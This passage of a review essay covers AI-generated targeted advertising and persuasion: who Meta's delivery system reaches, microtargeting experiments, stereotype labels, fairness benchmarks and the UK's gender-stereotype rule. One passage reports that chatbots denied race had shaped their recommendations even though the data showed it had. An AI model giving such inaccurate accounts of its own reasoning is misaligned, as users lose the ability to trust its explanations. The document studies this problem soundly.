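All three texts for women brought the audience closer to an even split. Adding any text at all could explain part of this shift, since the experiment didn't test a generic text. But the two tone ads make a good comparison, because Gemini wrote both and both include a call to conquer Europe's toughest trek. The share of men in the audience was 9.8 percentage points lower for the ad that opens with "Women" than for the one that opens with "Men".

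Two of the texts for older people cut their share of the audience to about 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. The ads with text reached more people for the same budget, so the number of older people reached fell less steeply, from roughly 530 to 390. El Fraihi and colleagues suggest that Meta's system predicted older people wouldn't be interested in this article, and that the tailoring made the ad look less relevant to everyone else without changing that prediction.

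This is a guess, because Meta's predictions are not public, and the ad texts only partly fit it. The ad with added themes never mentions age, yet it lost as many older people as the "Fellow adventurers (55+)" ad. The ad with selective emphasis doesn't mention age either, and it lost none. With one text per strategy, the cause could be any phrase in the ad. A rise of 1.5 points in men's share was significant but a rise of 4.7 points in young adults' share was not, so the researchers presumably calculated significance from something other than these medians. The large shifts are probably real, but someone should repeat the experiment with 20 texts per strategy and several products before treating them as typical.

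Missing an ad for a hiking article does little harm. If the ad were for a job or a savings account that pays 4%, people who never saw it could lose an opportunity, which would be an allocative harm. This could happen even if the text were accurate and inoffensive, and even if the bank had written it for older people to reach more of them. A study that examined only the wording would miss this harm, and the people affected would be unlikely to complain because they wouldn't know about the ad.

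El Fraihi and colleagues cite earlier audits in which Meta's system delivered ads unevenly by gender and race even though advertisers had not asked it to, and in which the people pictured in an ad affected who saw it. Language models make such cues easy to produce in text. In US lending, the revised Regulation B would probably help little, because its ban on discouragement does not cover ad placement. But wording can also widen access, as the women's ads did here by reducing a male majority.

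### Whether demographic tailoring persuades

Persuasion experiments avoid the problem with Meta's split tests because the researchers randomly assign which text each person reads. Most of these experiments concern politics. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), 8,587 Americans answered a questionnaire about themselves, and GPT-4 then wrote 200-word arguments, each on one of four issues. Some participants read an argument tailored to their own traits, such as age, gender and party, some read one tailored to a false profile, and some read a generic one. A control group read nothing.

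Compared with the control group, the generic argument moved opinions by 6.2 percentage points on average, the correctly tailored one by 4.8 and the wrongly tailored one by 3.1. The difference between the generic and correctly tailored arguments was not significant overall, but on two issues, sanctions against China and support for NATO, the tailored arguments were significantly weaker. Giving GPT-4 nine facts about the reader worked no better than giving it one.

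Hackenburg and Margetts offer stereotyping as one of three possible explanations, though they didn't test it. A model that reduces a varied group to its most common view may write messages that put off many people in that group. The other explanations are that the best arguments for a policy depend little on who is reading, and that GPT-4 lacks information about what these groups think.

Readers aged 46 and over were an exception, responding better to tailoring than younger people did. This seems to contradict the poor result for "Fellow adventurers (55+)", but the instructions differed. Hackenburg and Margetts told GPT-4 never to mention the reader's attributes, so older readers got arguments chosen for older people without being called old. The age result may also be due to chance, because it was one of several subgroup results. Hackenburg and Margetts later stressed in *Reply to Teeny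 and Matz* (2024) that they had tested one model with one prompt and had not shown that personalisation can't work.

Later experiments have mostly found small gains or none. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, on immigration and on politics in schools. Unusually, they tailored messages to marital status and income, along with age, gender, religion and other details. All the single messages moved opinions by a few points, and the tailored ones did no better than the generic ones. The experiments could have detected a difference of about 1.5 to 2 points. GPT-4 received all the personal details at once, so the results can't show what marital status or income contributed.

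Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied conversations instead of single messages, with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 19 models. Personalisation increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average and never by more than 1. Telling the model to provide facts and evidence increased it by 2.29 points. The 0.43-point increase is not purely a demographic effect, because the models also knew each person's initial view on the issue and the reasons for it.

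Wrong guesses about a reader can weaken a message more than correct guesses strengthen it. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) had Americans read posts written by people or by GPT-4.5, then gave them a ten-cent bonus that they could share among six cancer charities. Tailored posts were based on the reader's age, gender, politics and religiosity. Mistargeted posts were meant for someone quite different, so an older, religious, conservative man might see a post for a young, liberal, non-religious woman.

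In the first study by Caffier and colleagues, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more money than generic ones. In the second, with 642, a tailored post received 13.7% of the bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves. Its readers rated GPT-4.5's tailored and generic posts as about equally persuasive (4.93 and 4.94 out of 7) and its mistargeted posts as less so (4.55). Politics or religion may explain most of that drop, since the mistargeted posts changed every trait at once. Still, a stereotype is wrong for some members of a group, and those readers are in a similar position to the people who got a mistargeted post.

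Some results are more favourable to tailoring. The best known comes from *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (Salvi et al., 2024), in which people debated GPT-4 or another person. *Tailored Truths* (2025) describes the models in that experiment as about 80% more persuasive when they had the opponent's demographic details. But the figure compares GPT-4 with human debaters rather than with GPT-4 lacking those details, so it doesn't isolate the effect of tailoring.

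*Tailored Truths* also cites Tappin and colleagues, who found targeting by a few demographic traits 70% more effective than showing everyone the single best message. As Argyle and colleagues explain, Tappin's team tested finished messages first and used the responses to choose one for each group. They did not ask a model to imagine what each group would like. Matching a message to someone's values can help too. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues found that people would donate somewhat more to politicians whose generated messages matched their own ideology. *Sensed but Not Told*, published in November 2026, still describes the evidence on tailoring as divided.

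### When a group label puts people off

In most of these political experiments, researchers told the model to hide its tailoring, whereas phrases such as "man-style" and "Empowering women" make it obvious. Consumer research is more informative about such open labels. Kim, Barasz and colleagues (2023) argue in *Calculators for Women* that a label drives people away when it evokes a stereotype about a marginalised group they belong to. They call the mechanism *categorization threat*, the feeling of being reduced to a single identity without your consent.

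In one experiment, people chose between a green calculator and a purple one. When neither had a label, more women preferred the purple one, according to *Identity-Based Alienation*, a summary by UVA Darden, Kim's business school. Esade's *Calculators for women?* reports that women were half as likely to choose the purple calculator when it was labelled "for women". The marketer's belief that the colour appealed to women was correct on average, but adding the label cancelled the colour's advantage.

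The effect was strongest among people who felt that society looks down on their group, and even flattering stereotypes put them off. By this account, "man-style" should put readers off less than "Savings made beautiful", since men are not usually a marginalised group.

Kim and colleagues also found cases where a label does no harm. Asian consumers were less interested in a ginger and garlic cooking oil "for Asians" than in the same oil without a label, but adding "and food lovers" removed most of the difference. A label helped when it referred to a practical need. Black women were more likely to buy a sulfate-free shampoo labelled as made for them, because that formula suits their hair. The reference to divorce in "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce" might also help if the product met a need specific to divorced people, but these experiments covered gender and race, not marital status.

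In the live test on Meta, the ad that opened with "Women" did well among women, which seems to conflict with the calculator result. But the ad said nothing stereotypical, and tapping on an ad is less of a commitment than choosing a product labeled "for women". A message for women can also succeed by contradicting a stereotype. Del Carpio and Guadalupe's *More Women in Tech* reports field experiments in Peru and Mexico with women from low-income backgrounds who were potential applicants to a coding course. Applications doubled when the message countered the idea that women can't succeed in technology. The message included role models, information about earnings and access to a network of women, so it also gave readers practical reasons to apply.

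For age, the closest parallel is research on *elderspeak*, the slow, simplified and often sing-song way some people talk to older adults. In 1999 the psychologists Susan Kemper and Tamara Harden tested its features separately in an experiment in which older people followed spoken directions. More explanation and fewer nested clauses helped the listeners. Very short sentences, a slow pace and a high pitch did not help, and made them report more trouble communicating. Only part of the adjustment therefore met a need, and the rest reflected an idea of what old people are like. Pitch doesn't apply to written messages, but a model can still write in short, sugary sentences for readers over 65.

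### Whether stereotyped copy works

To show that stereotyped copy works, an advertiser would need evidence that text written for a group does better than generic text, and that the stereotype is the reason. The evidence that group-specific text does better is weak. Demographic tailoring by a model usually adds little, and a label can halve a product's appeal. There is hardly any evidence about the effect of the stereotype itself, because none of these experiments showed one audience two tailored texts that differed only in whether they contained a stereotype. The experiments don't establish that stereotypes generally backfire either, although the calculator experiment shows that they can for some people and some products.

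A bank could test how women respond to a stereotyped slogan by emailing its female customers one of three slogans at random: "Savings made beautiful", a slogan for women that mentions a benefit of the account instead of beauty, and a generic one. Email avoids Meta's delivery system, and the bank could count new accounts instead of clicks. If 2% of customers normally open an account, reliably detecting a rise to 2.4% would take about 21,000 customers per slogan.

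An ad that engages older people may still rarely reach them without targeting. In the live test, which reached only people aged 55 and over, the ad with added themes had the highest engagement of the five versions, at 20%. When El Fraihi and colleagues ran the same text without targeting, Meta's system showed it mostly to other people, and older people's share of the audience fell to 7.9%, the lowest of any version. An advertiser who looked only at engagement would have judged it the best version for older people.

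## Telling a stereotype from a reasonable adaptation

An advertiser who asks for a slogan for divorced people wants it to differ from the slogan for a general audience. If ChatGPT had written the same slogan for all 17 audiences in the audit by Yilmaz and Ashqar, their measures would have shown no bias, but the model would have ignored the instruction. If every difference counts as bias, the model cannot follow the instruction without being biased. But if any difference is acceptable because the advertiser asked for one, then so are "man-style" and much worse phrases.

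In principle,

difference between two messages = audience adaptation + stereotype.

Word counts and model judges measure how much messages differ between groups, but not how much of that difference is stereotype and how much is reasonable adaptation. To separate the two, somebody has to decide which differences are justified. That decision depends on facts about the audience and on values, neither of which can be determined from the text alone.

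### Tests that reward equal treatment

Most fairness researchers avoid having to tell a stereotype from a reasonable adaptation by making it the goal to treat all groups the same. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, examined 37 fairness benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 32 of them reward a model for treating groups alike. One rewards a model for giving the same answer about whether to go on a date with someone, whatever that person's age or gender.

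This goal produces errors when a difference between groups is real and relevant. The US military draft applies to men and not to women, for example, so a model that describes the law as the same for both is wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore sort benchmarks by what a correct answer depends on:

- A *descriptive* test asks about the world as it is, so facts settle the answer.
- A *normative* test asks what ought to happen, so the answer depends on a value that the test's designers should state.
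- A *correlation* test looks for associations, for instance by comparing how a model completes "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The prompt doesn't specify whether the answer should match the world as it is or as it should be.

They then wrote eight benchmarks, four descriptive and four normative, with 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half the questions and treats them equally in the other half. In one legal question, a shop forbids its staff to wear anything on their heads. To answer correctly, the model must distinguish a baseball cap, which the shop may refuse to allow, from a hijab, which it must accommodate.

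Two scores summarise the answers:

- difference awareness = right group named ÷ all questions that call for a distinction;
- contextual awareness = right group named ÷ (right group named + groups named when the answer was equal treatment).

Suppose a model names the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions that call for a distinction, and wrongly names a group in 200 of the 1,000 that don't. Its difference awareness is 600 ÷ 1,000 = 0.60, and its contextual awareness is 600 ÷ 800 = 0.75. A model that named a group every time, and the right one whenever a distinction was called for, would score 1 on difference awareness but only 0.5 on contextual awareness.

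Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on two established fairness benchmarks but rarely exceeded 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The researchers also tried four "debiasing" prompts, such as a request for an unbiased answer that does not rely on stereotypes. In nearly every case, these lowered difference awareness. A model that had correctly identified women as overrepresented in an occupation would then answer that neither gender was. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences led them to also draw distinctions where they shouldn't.

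The fall was much larger on the normative benchmarks, but harder to interpret. In one, models are asked whether there should be a greater effort to recruit Black or white Americans into an occupation, and the answer scored as correct assumes that affirmative action is right. The answer "neither" may reflect opposition to affirmative action rather than a failure to recognize underrepresentation. Wang and colleagues accept that people will dispute such values and advise users to choose benchmarks that suit their purpose. The fall on factual questions is harder to dismiss. It suggests that an advertiser who adds "avoid stereotypes" to a prompt could lose useful facts along with the clichés, although nobody seems to have tested this on advertising copy.

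### Why the slogan and message audits cannot settle the matter

Under this scheme, the audits of targeted text are correlation tests. The prompt "Create a marketing slogan for a savings product targeting a female individual" doesn't specify whether the slogan should reflect how women currently save, how the bank would like them to save, or nothing about women at all. The same is true of the climate messages that Islam collected and the paired messages that Pauli and colleagues compared. Wang and colleagues consider such tests useful for finding places to investigate further, which fairly describes what these audits have achieved.

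Researchers could turn the savings task into either a descriptive or a normative test. For a descriptive test, they might ask whether a 45-year-old or a 55-year-old can pay more into an American workplace retirement plan this year. The answer is the 55-year-old, because the contribution limit rises at 50. For a normative test, they would include a rule in the prompt, such as "mention the reader's gender only if it changes what the account does for them", and count how often the model broke it. Critics would then know what the rule was, even if they rejected it.

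### Whether models notice the differences

In an October 2026 reply, *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues argue that models can recognise relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier answer. They had ten models answer the four normative benchmarks in two steps, first deciding whether the question called for equal or different treatment, then choosing an answer. This method gave the highest difference awareness in 28 of 40 model-benchmark combinations, even though one rival method gave the models examples from the test itself.

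They also compared the internal activity associated with each principle in seven smaller models. In six of these models, the activity during normal answers leaned towards equal treatment in more than 70% of the scenarios.

The results of the first step weaken their case. Half the questions call for different treatment, but Llama 3 8B chose "different" at least 98.9% of the time on every benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna chose it for 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation. A model that nearly always chooses "different" will name a group more often, so it can score higher on difference awareness without judging any better. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut has moved to the first step. On two of the benchmarks, giving the models the wrong answer to the first step had little effect on their final performance.

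The experiment therefore shows that models can often name the relevant group when pushed to distinguish, but not that they distinguish in the right cases. Training them to distinguish also risks "harm drift", in which a model gives worse reasons than before, for example by adding a stereotype about gender or parenthood. *DART* (2026) found such drift in 7.5% of test questions that compared the harm of two statements and in 29.9% of those about religious populations.

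### Whether the user wants identity to count

When a chatbot advises an individual, that person's wishes might determine which differences are acceptable. Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested this for race in *Stereotype or Personalization?*, sending seven models about 120,000 invented requests to recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. Some users stated their race ("keep in mind, I am Black"), some only hinted at it by writing in a dialect or mentioning something associated with a racial group, and the rest gave no sign of it. For each answer, the researchers used government data to calculate the average share of people of the user's race in the recommended places.

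Stating a race had a large effect for everyone except white users. Mentioning an associated activity had a smaller but consistent effect, and dialect had hardly any. This order suggests that part of the effect of hints is reasonable. In the paper's example, a student volunteers with an organisation that mainly serves Black communities, and a model could treat that as an interest without guessing the student's race. Dialect gives no information about what a student wants, and it barely changed which places the models recommended, but it did change the reasons they gave. The models talked more about lenient admissions to Hispanic students and more about part-time work to Black students, although all of them had described the same concerns about cost.

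The researchers then had each user ask whether race had influenced the answer. The neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended to Black users were 36.5% Black on average when it said yes and 17.1% when it said no, compared with 12.5% when the request gave no sign of race. The other models also denied an influence that was visible in the data, though not in every case. For example, the universities that GPT-4o mini recommended to Black users were 11.18% Black on average when it said no, almost the same as the 11.17% when the request gave no sign of race. A model cannot compare its answer with the one it would have given somebody else, so these denials are better understood as unreliable guesses than as lies.

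Kantharuban and colleagues conclude that a model should use identity only when the user wants it to, make neutral assumptions otherwise, and always disclose when identity played a part. But they also found that requests with no sign of the user's race got recommendations close to those for white users, so leaving identity out suited some users better than others.

Their criterion works reasonably well when someone asks for advice, but it fails for advertising, where one person writes the prompt and another reads the result. Every slogan passes if "the user" means the bank, because the bank wants identity to count whenever it names a group. If "the user" means the reader, who has asked for nothing, every slogan fails, even one that tells her about a benefit she is entitled to.

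Only the disclosure part carries over. A bank can imagine telling the reader why she got this version and consider whether she would accept the reason. Consumer research suggests that reasons matter. *Fairness Perceptions in Demographic Targeting* (Shaddy, Friedman and Toubia, 2025) reports 14 experiments with 9,399 people, who generally considered demographic targeting less fair than advertising to everyone. They minded it less when belonging to the group indicated something about what people wanted, when people could control whether they belonged, or when the company seemed to have little choice.

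UCLA Anderson Review's summary of this research, *Ads Using Personalized Tracking Raised Privacy Concerns. The Substitute Isn’t Problem-Free*, describes an experiment in which nearly 400 Black participants rated the fairness of a plaster campaign from 1 to 9. A campaign aimed at Black customers because they would supposedly find the designs more appealing scored 6.24, while one aimed at everybody scored 6.99. When the reason was that the plasters matched darker skin, the campaign aimed at Black customers scored 7.20 and the one aimed at everybody scored 7.17.

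Marketers may be poor judges of what readers will accept. Shaddy and colleagues surveyed 164 business students and found that they did not consider demographic targeting less fair than broad advertising.

### The British rule on gender stereotypes

In the United Kingdom, the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) has to make this distinction case by case when it rules on complaints. It applies codes written by the Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) and its broadcasting counterpart. Since June 2019, these codes have banned gender stereotypes that are "likely to cause harm, or serious or widespread offence".

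The ban does not cover every stereotype. CAP's *Advertising guidance on depicting gender stereotypes likely to cause harm* permits ads that show a woman cleaning or a man doing home repairs, and ads for products designed for one gender. An ad is a problem if it suggests that a role or trait always belongs to one gender alone, is the only option for that gender, or never occurs in another. The ASA usually considers a stereotype from the point of view of the people it describes, and is unlikely to accept humour as an excuse.

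CAP summarises rulings on both sides of the line. The ASA upheld complaints against these ads:

- PeoplePerHour, a marketplace for freelancers, used the line "You do the girl boss thing. We'll do the SEO thing" (SEO is search engine optimisation). The ASA decided that "girl boss" presented a female boss as a novelty and that the second sentence implied women need help with technology.
- The food company Mondelez showed two new fathers who were so distracted that their babies went round on a restaurant's conveyor belt. The ASA decided that the ad blamed their failure on their being men.
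- Volkswagen contrasted men having adventures with a woman sitting passively in a caring role.

It cleared these:

- Buxton, a brand of bottled water, showed a female ballet dancer, a male drummer and a male rower. The activities were stereotypical, but the ad presented them as equally demanding and the people as equally driven.
- Foster's, a lager, joked that men avoid commitment and women are desperate to settle down. The ASA expected viewers to recognise an absurd parody.

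The Mondelez and Foster's rulings are hard to reconcile with a simple rule, because both ads joked about a familiar stereotype. The ASA distinguished the Foster's ad on the grounds that it exaggerated the stereotype so much that nobody would take it as a claim about all men or all women.

"Empowering women, one dollar at a time!" somewhat resembles the "girl boss" ad, since it mentions gender when the product has nothing to do with it. But it is much less patronising, so a complaint would probably fail. "Savings made easy, man-style!" comes closer to suggesting that a trait belongs to one gender, but it may be too silly to harm anyone.

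The British standard has limits for this purpose. It covers gender stereotypes and, according to its guidance, stereotypes about age or marriage can make these worse. The guidance doesn't mention income. The ASA also assesses ads individually, so it would not notice a pattern that appears only across many slogans.

### Four questions to ask of a targeted message

None of these sources provides a complete test for targeted text, but together they suggest four questions.

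1. **Does the attribute change the relevant facts?** The facts might concern the product, the law or the reader's situation. A higher pension limit from the age of 50 qualifies, and so does a bandage that matches the reader's skin.
2. **Is the claimed difference true, and large compared with the variation inside the group?** Suppose 40% of women and 30% of men worry about bank fees. The difference is real, but a message about fees for women alone would be beside the point for 60% of women and would miss 30% of men.
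3. **Does the message leave out information that another group receives?** This can happen even when every statement is true. El Fraihi and colleagues give the example of one hiking article that yields an ad about endurance for men and an ad about scenery for women. Little depends on that choice, but much more would if one version of a savings ad omitted the interest rate.
4. **Would the reader accept the reason if somebody told her?** The sender should be able to complete the sentence "We wrote this for you because you are divorced, and…" without embarrassment. The best way to answer this question is to ask some divorced people.

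The first three questions are largely descriptive, so evidence can settle them, except for the choice of what counts as relevant or large. The fourth is normative. Here is how six real outputs do on these questions. The first four are slogans from the audit by Yilmaz and Ashqar, the fifth is a message Mistral Large wrote for Islam's study, and the last is from Llama's argument against a carbon tax in the experiment by Pauli and colleagues.

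| Message and audience | Relevant facts differ? | Difference true and large? | Information left out? | Reader would accept the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Savings made beautiful" (women) | No | No evidence | No | Unlikely |
| "Secure your golden years" (40 and over) | For some | Only near retirement | No | Depends on age |
| "Rebuild your nest egg after divorce" (divorced people) | Often | Yes, if the divorce is recent | No | Often |
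| "Unlock the Power of Every Dollar" ($10,000–$60,000) | Yes | Yes | Not in the slogan | Disputed |
| Clean energy will "save cash for fishing trips" (men over 65) | No | True on average, but most don't fish | No | Probably |
| "As a woman, you understand the importance of budgeting" (women) | Partly | No | Yes | Unlikely |

The budgeting argument is the worst of these, although its tone is respectful. Women head most single-parent households in the United States, so a tax that raises grocery prices may well affect more women than men. But the sentence describes all women as having the same experience, and men need to budget too. The version for men discussed jobs and technology, which the version for women left out. A woman who learned that the campaign had kept the jobs argument from her because of her gender would have good reason to object.

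"Savings made beautiful" is easier to rule out as a reasonable adaptation, because a woman's gender changes nothing about the account. The rest of that slogan is more debatable. Wang and colleagues mention John Rawls's principle that inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. That principle could justify offering women a better product or useful information, but the word "empowering" provides neither.

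The "golden years" slogan does poorly on the second question because "40 and over" is such a broad age group. Most judges would accept the same phrase for people about to retire.

The divorce slogan passes for many readers, but judges could still disagree about it. A recently divorced woman might accept that people in her position often need to rebuild their savings, and still want to know how the bank found out about her divorce. The four questions don't cover that objection because they concern only the message. They also don't settle whether the slogan passes if seven in ten divorced readers find it helpful and three find it painful. The British phrase "serious or widespread" offers one answer, since serious offence to a few people can be enough to fail a message, while mild offence has to be common.

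ChatGPT offered people earning $100,000 to $150,000 "the power of your income" and people earning up to $60,000 "the Power of Every Dollar". A reader could reasonably take the low-income slogan as recognition that small sums matter more when money is tight, or as a hint that poorer people should watch every small expense. In a full advertisement, the third question would matter more, because low earners need to know the interest rate and the fees whatever the slogan is.

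The fishing message is a stereotype by any ordinary definition, since it applies a belief about older men to a reader because of his age and sex. It is also close to harmless, because more American men than women fish, the message still includes the promise of lower costs, and nothing in it suggests that women don't fish. The British rule would probably allow it. A strict judge would still replace the fishing trips with something most readers do. One such message matters little, and Mistral wrote another to older men about their grandchildren's future. The case for a change would be stronger if most of its messages to older men mentioned fishing, so an auditor should apply these questions to a whole set of messages as well as to single ones.

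### Prompting by need instead of group

In most of these cases, the group label stands in for a situation that the prompt could have described directly.

| Group label | Need or situation |
|---|---|
| Women | People going back to work after years of caring for family |
| People aged 40 and over | People who plan to retire within ten years |
| Divorced people | People who have just divided their savings with a former partner |
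| People earning $10,000–$60,000 | People who can save $20 a month and want to avoid fees |

This kind of prompt gives the model a fact to write about, so it is less likely to fill the message with ideas about the group. The message can also reach people the label leaves out, such as a man who stayed at home with his children, and avoid a divorced woman who remarried twenty years ago. The advertiser doesn't have to know who is in the situation. It can show the ad to everyone and let readers recognise themselves. This should also help with fairness, since Shaddy and colleagues found that people object less to targeting when they have some control over whether they belong to the group.

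No published experiment seems to have compared a language model's output on the same task when it is given a group label and when it is given a description of a need. The evidence is indirect and comes mostly from consumer research. It includes the plasters and the shampoo for Black women that UVA Darden describes, and two large tests on Facebook. In the first test, more than 135,000 women saw an ad for an alcoholic seltzer. The click rate was 1.39% for a generic version and 0.86% for one that began "You're a woman" and called the drink "for women". In the second, with nearly 378,000 users, the targeted ad mentioned nutrients relevant to women, and the targeted and generic versions both had a click rate of 0.68%.

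UCLA Anderson Review reports that the gap closed, but this was because the generic rate was half what it had been in the first test. The targeted rate was also lower. The tests used different ads, so the rates aren't strictly comparable, but they provide no sign that a relevant need attracted extra clicks. At most, they suggest that it kept targeting from reducing clicks. Facebook's delivery system may also have shown the versions to different kinds of women.

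*Escaping the crosshairs* (2014) supports a milder version of the remedy, which keeps the label but doesn't tell readers how to live up to it. The study found that people were less likely to buy when a message defined how to express an identity than when it only mentioned the identity. Its examples include the satellite television company DirecTV, which told people who call themselves sports fans that they "gotta have" its service. "Man-style" has a similar fault, while "after divorce" only mentions a circumstance.

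Tailoring to personality also avoids demographic labels, but its results are mixed. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people rated model-written ads for readers high in openness to experience at 4.14 when the ad matched their personality and 3.71 when it didn't. In another comparison in the same study, the unmatched ads did better, though not significantly. Personality is also not a need, so we would learn little about the savings prompts even if matching ads to personality clearly worked.

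Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Personalization of Large Language Models* that grouping users into personas requires less data than tailoring to an individual, so group labels will probably remain common. An advertiser who knows only that a mailing list consists of divorced people can still improve the prompt by first asking the model which facts about saving differ for them, such as a change of beneficiary or a claim on a former spouse's pension, and then asking for copy that uses only those facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried a similar two-step method, and their results suggest that a person should check the list before the model writes anything. A model that nearly always classifies a question as calling for different treatment will probably list a "relevant difference" for almost any audience.

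Describing a need can also bring the stereotype back. "People going back to work after years of caring for family" mostly describes women, so a model may still generate "beautiful" in response. An advertiser can check for this by generating a few dozen slogans from the description and looking for words about appearance or gender, which the prompt doesn't call for.
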